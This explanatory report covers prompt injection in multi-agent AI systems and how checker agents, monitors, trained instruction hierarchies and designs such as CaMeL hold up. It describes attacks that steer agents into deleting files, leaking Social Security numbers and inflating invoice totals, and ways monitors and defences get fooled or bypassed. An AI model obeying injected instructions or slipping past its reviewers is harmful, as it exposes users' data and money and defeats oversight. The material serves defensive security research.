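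Limiting what an agent can see reduces the data an attacker can steal through it, but also leaves the agent with less context for judging a strange request. If the payments agent could see a supplier's invoice, it might notice that the invoice contained a request to change a different supplier's account. When it sees only the orchestrator's instruction to make the change, nothing in its context shows that anything is wrong.

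Dividing work among agents cannot contain an attack that stays within one agent's job. For example, a hijacked agent that reads invoices can report €48,000 for an invoice of €4,800 without using a forbidden tool or recruiting another agent. The payments agent will then queue the larger amount unless something checks it against the purchase order.

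## Why can agents not be relied on to check each other?

To catch the false €48,000 total, the manufacturer could add a checking agent that compares the invoice with the purchase order before the payments agent queues anything. This would catch honest misreadings and probably many dishonest ones, but an attacker may have written one of the two documents it has to read.

### The case for a second agent

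After forty steps, a worker agent's context is full of its own earlier output, and a mistake at step five can affect every later step. A second agent has the advantage of starting without that history. Software companies already use this. At OpenAI, an automated reviewer examines every proposed change to its code and has caught problems serious enough to block a launch.

A checking agent can also have a narrower job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to act outside it, a separate agent approves or denies the action. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

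In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. In synthetic tests, it denied 99.3% of actions caused by injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent was merely overeager.

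Having one agent check another is attractive for security because an attacker has to fool both. Suppose injections hijack the worker 10% of the time and the checker misses 10% of those hijacks, so that only 1% of attacks succeed. A second checker that missed 10% of the remaining hijacks would cut that to 0.1%. By this reasoning, a company could make the risk as small as it wanted by adding more agents, without waiting for better models.

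Multiplying the worker's and checker's failure rates to estimate how often both fail is valid only if the attacker cannot reach the checker and the checker is no more likely to fail when the worker has failed. Agents built on language models often meet neither condition.

### When the checker reads the same text

A checker has to read a document to find out whether a worker has reported it correctly. If the document contains an injection, the injection enters the checker's context too.

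*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents one such case. A user asked a group of agents for advice on Python programming from a page that also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. A second agent, acting as verifier, fetched the page independently. It correctly confirmed the title, the headings and the nine topics the user wanted, but it also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its answer to the user did not mention the missing file.

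This was a single run, so it gives no failure rate, and the worker and the verifier ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.5. Still, the verifier's report was accurate, because the advice was on the page. Checking the answer could not reveal what else the worker had done. The verifier also did not need a tool that could delete files, and without one it could have fallen for the same injection without causing harm.

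Any monitor that runs on a language model can itself be targeted by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers sometimes misled their monitor into approving commands.

Asking more agents to check may not help, because agents tend to trust each other's reports. In a response to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) warns of false consensus, in which one compromised agent sways the others. The agents may then agree because of a single injected document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that an injection can still pass between agents that are each protected separately. In its example, text from a web page ended up in another agent's instructions.

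### OMNI-LEAK

A company could instead let the checker read only the worker's report, not the original document. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the orchestrator read only such reports.

Their system resembled ones that companies use to answer questions about their own data. An orchestrator received the user's question and could call on a database agent, which turned questions into SQL queries, and a notification agent, which sent emails. The database had a public table of employees' departments and a private table of their Social Security numbers. Access controls let the database agent read the private table only if the user had permission, so an attacker without it could not get the numbers by asking for them.

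The attacker instead put an injection in the department name field of the public table and waited for a user with access to the Social Security numbers to ask an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in. If the attack succeeded, the database agent read the injection, retrieved the numbers and got the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the user had permission to see the data.

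Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs for each. They combined ten attacks, five user questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times. Each attack had two versions, one with knowledge of the database's structure and one without. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of queries per leak when the same model filled all three roles, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

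| Model | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this setup and often identified the injections as suspicious. Naik and colleagues tested it as the orchestrator, which sees all the agents' reports and was instructed to verify them, with GPT-4.1 mini in the other two roles. Data still leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Sonnet 4 received no direct sign of an attack.

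The stronger orchestrator did help a little, since the system leaked data once every 4 to 9 queries when GPT-4.1 mini filled every role. The reverse arrangement, with GPT-4.1 mini as orchestrator and Sonnet 4 in the other roles, was much safer. It had no leaks in four of the six conditions, and one leak per 84 queries and one per 250 in the other two. The choice of model mattered more for reading untrusted text than for supervising. A company that saves money by using a cheap model for routine reading and an expensive one for supervision would therefore be safer swapping them.

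A second agent can make an attack easier. Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with one working under an orchestrator. These systems had no email tool, so the attacker tried to have the private data copied into the public table. When the attacker did not know the database's structure, GPT-4.1 leaked data once in 167 to 250 queries when working alone, but once in 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. Adding an orchestrator made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. The results showed no consistent pattern across models, so a company can't assume that an extra agent will act as a check.

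In the same tests, Sonnet 4's resistance was narrower than it first appeared. When the attacker knew the structure and wanted the data copied instead of emailed, Sonnet 4 leaked it once in every 9 to 15 queries, although the wording was almost the same as in the email attacks. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to recognise phishing that involves a suspicious email address. If so, a checker that does well against one kind of attack may do badly against a close variant.

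Naik and colleagues warn that even a low success rate can be misleading. They calculate that in a company of 100 people, an attack that succeeds once in 500 queries could leak sensitive data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query a day, can access the private data and asks a question that retrieves the injected record. The chance of at least one leak in five days is then about 63%. If only three people in the personnel department had access, 500 queries would take about eight months. But one leak can be enough, since each one from the largest test database contained all 100 employees' numbers.

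The five models are now old. Current models are much harder to hijack, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find fewer leaks. A better orchestrator still could not detect a warning sign that the worker had removed, but it could notice that a question about somebody's department is no reason to email Social Security numbers to a stranger.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Even if an attacker cannot influence the checkers' instructions, several checkers may miss the same attacks. Suppose two checking agents examine every payment, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. In general, the share that both miss is

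P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checkers always miss the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second checker still helps, but more than five times as many attacks get through as the independent calculation predicts.

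*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The next table applies those correlations to the two payment checkers.

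| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Second misses an attack that the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.50 (worked example) | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 6.4% | 64% |

More checkers add little. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

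n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

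The models were not under attack, and their task was judging sentences, which differs from detecting a hijack. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, where a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. But difficulty that the models shared explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel again performed about as well as two independent votes.

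Buying the checker from another developer may help less than a company expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one of its datasets, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. If a company upgrades both its worker and its checker, each could therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be more likely to coincide.

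The evidence is mixed on whether an injection that works against one model will also work against another. Some attack strategies in the public competition worked against several developers' models, but Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt a strategy from one model to another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. They also published 95 attacks that worked against Alibaba's Qwen but against none of the closed models, so a checker running on one of the closed models might have caught them. The researchers chose these attacks because they had not transferred, so the count cannot be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

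Two agents running on the same model are the riskiest pair. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls such agents "low variance" because they tend to act alike where people would differ. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a coding project. When one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

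Discussion between checkers does not reliably solve this. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, and the facts needed to choose correctly were split among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only one member of a panel has seen a sign of an attack, the others may outvote it.

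An attacker can also search for attacks that both checkers miss. If 5.5% of attacks get past both checkers, an attacker who makes ten different attempts has about a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% if only 1% get past both.

### What checking still achieves

Checks can still lower the risk considerably. In the worked example, the second checker nearly halves the number of missed attacks even when the correlation is 0.5.

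Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the Trajectory Labs evaluation of coding agents. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without review, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's Auto-review. By that comparison, the reviewer stopped about seven in ten attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The reviewer also let through about three in ten of the attacks that got past the worker, far more than the 0.7% it missed in OpenAI's synthetic injection tests. If it had missed only 0.7% here, the final success rate would have been about 0.13%. The attacks that hijack a capable worker may also be the hardest for a checker to recognise. But the reviewer examines only actions that leave the sandbox, so some attacks may never have reached it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of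 Auto-review by the time the results came out.

The same evaluation provides little evidence of how much checking helped Anthropic's own models. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on them succeeded, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor or filter at every step of a multi-agent system, including before and after each message between agents, with an immediate alert to a person if something looks suspicious. In their experiment, a monitor on what the database agent read could have examined the injection before GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased it. Anthropic advises combining different kinds of control instead of adding more of the same kind. Correlated errors are a good reason to do this, because a third model reading the same document is likely to miss much of what the first two missed.

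### Comparing the action with the request

A check is less exposed to prompt injection if it does not read the untrusted text. It can instead compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker of this kind. Before the agent takes a potentially harmful action, a second model reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, because hostile text enters through them. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that a hijacked agent's justifications can't influence the checker's decision. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the company's secret keys to an outside address for "validation". The checker receives the agent's attempt to send the keys but not the file, and it can block the attempt because the user did not request it.

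This kind of check could also have stopped the leaks under Sonnet 4. The checker would have been given only the user's question about a department and the proposed email full of Social Security numbers, so the database agent's paraphrase would not have affected it.

Google's Chrome browser uses a similar design for its agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto any proposed action. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main agent, but it has a simpler job.

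An attacker could still influence either checker, because a hijacked agent chooses the action and its details may include text or values from the attacker. But a tool call usually leaves the attacker much less room for persuasion than a web page does.

This protection also means that the checker may see too little to judge the action. If a coding agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, Anthropic's checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The same problem arises with the invoice agent. The clerk asked it to process the month's invoices, and it proposes to pay a known supplier €48,000. The payment doesn't conflict with the request, and the evidence that the amount is wrong is in the documents that the checker doesn't read.

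A checker that knows what the user said may still misjudge what the user wanted. Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them, a rough estimate given the small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

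Delegation makes it harder to judge what the user has authorised. The orchestrator's instruction looks like the user's to a checker that watches only a sub-agent, so anything the orchestrator requests seems authorised. ServiceNow's records agent was in a similar position when another agent called it during an administrator's session.

Anthropic runs a check when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It runs another when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. The second check examines the sub-agent's full history of actions, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. The orchestrator still receives them and has to decide what to do.

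A company can give a checker more context without exposing it to an outsider's text. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the checker mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The miss rate in Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those tests used attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the checker also improved on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Similarly, a company could give the invoice agent's checker the purchase order amount directly from the company's own system.

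### Checks in ordinary code

Once the checker has that amount, the comparison does not need a language model. A few lines of code can stop any payment that exceeds the purchase order, regardless of the invoice's wording.

Chrome uses code for some of its checks. According to Parker, the browser requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits any listed sensitive site, such as a banking site. Another rule allows the model to write only web addresses that are already known and public.

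Ordinary code can have gaps too, as EchoLeak and ForcedLeak showed, but a programmer can close a gap and test that it stays closed. Code also tends to fail for different reasons than a language model, so it should be less likely than another agent to miss the attacks that the worker misses.

A check is only as trustworthy as the data it uses. If an invoice agent can edit purchase orders, an attacker who hijacks it can change an order to match a false total. The company has to keep the reference data where the agent can't alter it.

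A rule in code also needs something definite to compare, such as an amount, an account number or an address. A checker can't judge whether a summary of a customer's complaint is fair without reading what the customer wrote.

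## What protects a single agent?

Checking agents try to stop a hijacked worker before it does damage, but a company can also make the worker harder to hijack. Developers do this by training the model to rank instructions by their source, and by marking or filtering the text it reads. These methods make an injection less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Developers can also design the agent so that text from outsiders can't determine its actions, even if the text misleads a model. That design offers a narrow guarantee, but agents built this way complete fewer tasks.

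### Training models to rank instructions

Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. If the system message said to keep a PIN secret and the user asked for it, the model was supposed to refuse. OpenAI has since added a level between the system and the user for developers who build products on its models. The 2024 version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and relied on other language models to grade the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*.

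Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current training method and define the hierarchy formally. The model considers each role in turn, starting with the system message:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets share any response, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise

Here C_i is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, and B_i is the set left after the model considers that role. B_0 contains every possible response. The model therefore follows a lower role's instructions when they fit with everything above them, and otherwise ignores them.

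This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction need not conflict with any other. The clerk might ask the agent to process an invoice that contains an instruction to change another supplier's bank account. The agent could do both, so the rule, taken literally, would allow the change. Developers also have to teach the model that instructions in a tool's output have no authority. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests for this stricter behaviour. A model can fail by following an instruction in a tool's output even if it could still finish the user's task.

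Training is difficult because a model can learn a shortcut, such as refusing any request that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues used very simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a certain number. They included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. During training, an attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of the model being trained, and revised it based on the outcome. The model being trained then earned a reward for resisting the revised message.

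The method raised GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On a public test that also includes injections, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

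The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks and revise their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the figure fell to 7.1%. Most tasks involved getting the model to break a rule about what it may write, so the rates don't measure how often an outsider could hijack an agent. The checker's benefit is also uncertain, because 11.7% and 7.1% represent only about 31 and 19 successes.

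Even a well-trained model may prioritize a user's instructions over a tool's less reliably than it prioritizes the system's over a user's. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system's instructions 84.6% of the time when a user's input conflicted with them, but followed the user's instructions only 69.6% of the time when a tool's output conflicted with them. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

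Several models were better at resisting injected instructions to make unauthorised tool calls than injected instructions to change the language or factual content of an answer. An invoice agent with this weakness might refuse to change a bank account but still report a false total.

### Marking and filtering what the agent reads

Developers can also change the text before the model reads it, without retraining the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so the model can more easily tell where it came from. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so the last instruction the model reads is legitimate. A detector is a separate classifier, usually a small language model, that labels text as safe or hostile. The software can then block the text or remove the suspicious part.

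All of these defences are easy to add to an existing agent, and many did very well in their designers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

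Two of the defences were mainly for jailbreaks. The table shows results for eight of the others.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Above 90% for each |
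| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In tests against a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% with spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and 2% with Meta SecAlign. The defences blocked those attacks but did not make the agent much safer against new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defences and those that worked without them.

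In a competition with more than 500 participants, people together found a working attack for every scenario in a selected group. An automated search on the same scenarios succeeded 69% of the time.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had a lot of computing power and an automated search with access to each detector's confidence that an attempt was hostile. An attacker who emails an invoice to a company would not see that score, but three of the four detectors are not proprietary, so the attacker could practise against a private copy. The rates are for attackers who keep revising their attempts, so they can't be compared with the per-attempt success rates that developers publish for their models.

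Other kinds of training may still work despite Meta SecAlign's failure. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalize to new ones, and that in related fields, only training that keeps generating attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI's hierarchy training generates attacks this way. But when Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

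### Do these defences work in longer tasks?

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six defences in AgentDojo's simulated bank, where agents make several tool calls to finish a job. The defences were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, rewording the untrusted text, keyword filtering and a second model acting as judge. They ran each combination of model and defence through 576 scenarios.

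The defences did almost nothing to prevent hijacking. Qwen3-14B was the most resistant of the three models for which the researchers report these results. With no defence, it called the tool the attacker wanted in 82% of scenarios. With each defence, it did so in 83% to 89%. Spotlighting performed worst, with about 39 more hijacks than with no defence. The other two models called the attacker's tool in 97% to 100% of scenarios regardless of the defence.

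Zhu and colleagues suggest that some defences distract the model. But the study tested small open models that obey almost any injection, which may have had little resistance for a warning to strengthen. That probably also explains part of the gap between these results and Nasr's, where spotlighting stopped most of the fixed attacks. The study is a poor guide to how often attacks would hijack a current frontier model, but it shows that a defence may work differently on another model.

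Results from stronger models are broadly similar. Guo and colleagues found that measures such as prompt sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After hierarchy training, the same measures improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. McCauley and colleagues likewise found that warnings about prompt injection helped only some models. A company should therefore test a warning or marker with its own model before paying for the extra text on every call.

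Zhu and colleagues had more success with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity just as a tool's result arrives. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 97% of hijacks and raised a false alarm on 5% of normal runs. But the test runs contained the same types of attack as the training runs, and nobody tried to evade the classifier, so it hasn't been tested in the way that broke the other detectors. The false alarms would also be a problem, since a company whose agents read 5,000 harmless documents a day would have about 250 interruptions.

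Detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks, so Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence. Most of the injections that Google found on live web pages were crude. Detectors offer much less protection against an attacker who targets a particular company and keeps trying.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

The alternative is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model and to limit the harm that follows. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

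*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind, which divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

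Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model refers to the email and the summary by name and never reads either. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no way to delete anything.

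Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user into doing something harmful.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's email address in a file of meeting notes. An injection in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead, without changing which tools the assistant calls. The privileged model receives only the variable's name, so it would send the document to the attacker.

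### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. It keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes a complete program at the start, and a special interpreter executes it line by line. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

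The privileged model sees the request and a description of the available tools. From these alone, it writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The privileged model writes both the program and the reminder's subject and text before any model reads the email.

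The interpreter then runs the first line, which fetches the email, and tags the text with its source. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, and they can also record who is allowed to read the data.

On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only output formatted as an email address, so the model can't return a paragraph of new instructions. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.

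Before the third line sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In Willison's example, the agent may always fetch an email, but may send one without asking only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is in the user's trusted contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the software asks the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contained an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. It would have no effect, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. An instruction to return a different address might cause the quarantined model to return it, but the interpreter would find that the address was not on the trusted list and ask the user before sending.

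CaMeL's interpreter decides whether to allow an action by comparing tags with rules. Unlike a checking agent, it does not use a language model for this decision, so no wording in the email can override the rules. Willison considered CaMeL the first credible protection against prompt injection that did not depend on adding more AI.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can follow only the paths in that plan. Untrusted text can't add a tool call to it.

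For the manufacturer's invoice agent, the program might read the reference number and total from each invoice, look up the purchase order and queue a payment to the account on file. It has no step that changes a supplier's record, so a request in an invoice can't cause such a change, however persuasive the request is and whichever model reads it.

The data can still be wrong under this guarantee. If the quarantined model returns €48,000 for an invoice of €4,800, the program uses the wrong amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the content of that email, though it can't change the recipient or make the assistant send another one.

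A policy such as the purchase order limit can stop some of these attacks, but somebody has to write and maintain it. A policy that asks the user about every unfamiliar address may fail if the user gets tired and approves everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and state that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

Attackers can also use untrusted data to control which of the plan's existing paths the agent takes, which researchers call branch steering. Suppose the program queues a payment if the invoice is marked as approved, and otherwise sends the invoice to the clerk. An attacker can get a payment queued just by marking the invoice as approved, even though the agent follows its plan exactly. The program would be safer if it looked up the approval in the company's own records.

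This is a bigger problem for agents that operate websites, because the planner has to prepare for many possible screens. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that uses a map of each website's permitted operations to limit the routes an agent can take and the data it can use on each route. Before anyone corrected them, COBRA's automatically drafted maps contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one test and 18 of 26 in another. COBRA can enforce rules only on values that appear in the agent's requests to a site or tool, so it can't place a firm limit on a total that never appears in a request.

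All of these designs trust the user's own request. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions arrived as the employee's own query, so CaMeL's privileged model would have written a plan to carry them out. A user who pastes text from a hostile website into a request creates the same problem.

The interpreter can also have bugs, which engineers can fix. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect connections between data, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable stays at "no" and keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depended on the email.

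### The cost in completed tasks

Some jobs can't be planned before the agent has read the data. A user might ask an assistant to do whatever a customer's email requests. The email determines which tools the assistant needs, so the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email, which would remove the protection. A coding agent has a similar problem when an error message determines what it should do next.

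*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in industrial asset management, using five models. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each system had an orchestrator and four other agents, all using CaMeL, so the reduction could be different for an agent working alone.

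Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that discovers it needs another step can take it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already allows for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as if nothing had changed. The privileged model also needed an added description of what every tool returns, because it writes code to handle results it will never see.

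In the paper's attack tests, running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded, even without CaMeL. A company using that model would have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and seen no security gain on this test. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have worked, so the benefit to that company would be protection against attacks that have not been written yet.

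Planning in advance may limit agents less as models get better at it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that computer-use agents could complete useful work from a single plan written in advance, contrary to what many expected. Vague tasks remained the main difficulty, because the planner had to allow for many more starting points and possible failures. Because the plans don't depend on earlier failures, the system can generate several at once and combine them, though this takes more computing.

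Tracking where data came from can also reduce how often an agent needs a person's approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports AgentDojo tests in which a basic agent needed approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents with this tracking, because it could not show that an action was safe. Both kinds of agent completed the same share of tasks.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

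A company doesn't need CaMeL for every agent. CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, and some of the others are much simpler. A customer service agent, for example, might choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The agent never reads the result of an action, so text in that result can't influence it.

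Another pattern suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to accounting. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file included by mistake, as they could by sending a fake invoice, but the file can't affect how the agent handles the other files or make it look for anything else.

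These patterns have few drawbacks when a job is narrow and repetitive, as invoice processing usually is. They are less suitable for an agent that has to investigate a problem and decide what to do as it learns more.

Wen and colleagues designed AGENTSYS for such cases. Its main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the full output in its own context and returns only the fields the main agent asked for, in a fixed format. The main agent can read these fields before choosing its next step, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance.

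On AgentDojo, this isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. Adding checks on the workers' tool calls and the text they read reduced it to 0.78%. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an agent with no defence.

Wen and colleagues therefore avoided CaMeL's drop in completed tasks but gave up its guarantee. The workers' answers can influence which tool the main agent calls next, and any field that allows a full sentence can contain an injected instruction. AGENTSYS also withstood its designers' adaptive attacks, which is encouraging, but Data Sentinel had passed its own designers' adaptive tests too, and it was one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

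## Does securing each agent secure the whole system?

A company that splits work among several agents could give each of them a design like CaMeL, in which the model that plans never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that this doesn't make the whole system safe, even if an attacker can't hijack any single agent. A CaMeL agent trusts whatever its user tells it, and for most agents in a larger system, the user is another agent.

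### Control-flow integrity

A single CaMeL agent has control-flow integrity because only trusted information determines its plan, so untrusted text can't add a tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the same definition to a system of agents. It covers systems arranged as a tree, in which a parent agent calls a child agent as if it were a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. An orchestrator with several workers is the simplest case.

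When a child agent is considered alone, everything its parent wrote counts as trusted, but for the whole system, only the request from the person at the top does. The attack exploits the fact that a parent's instruction can contain text that person never wrote.

### Three protected agents and an unwanted email

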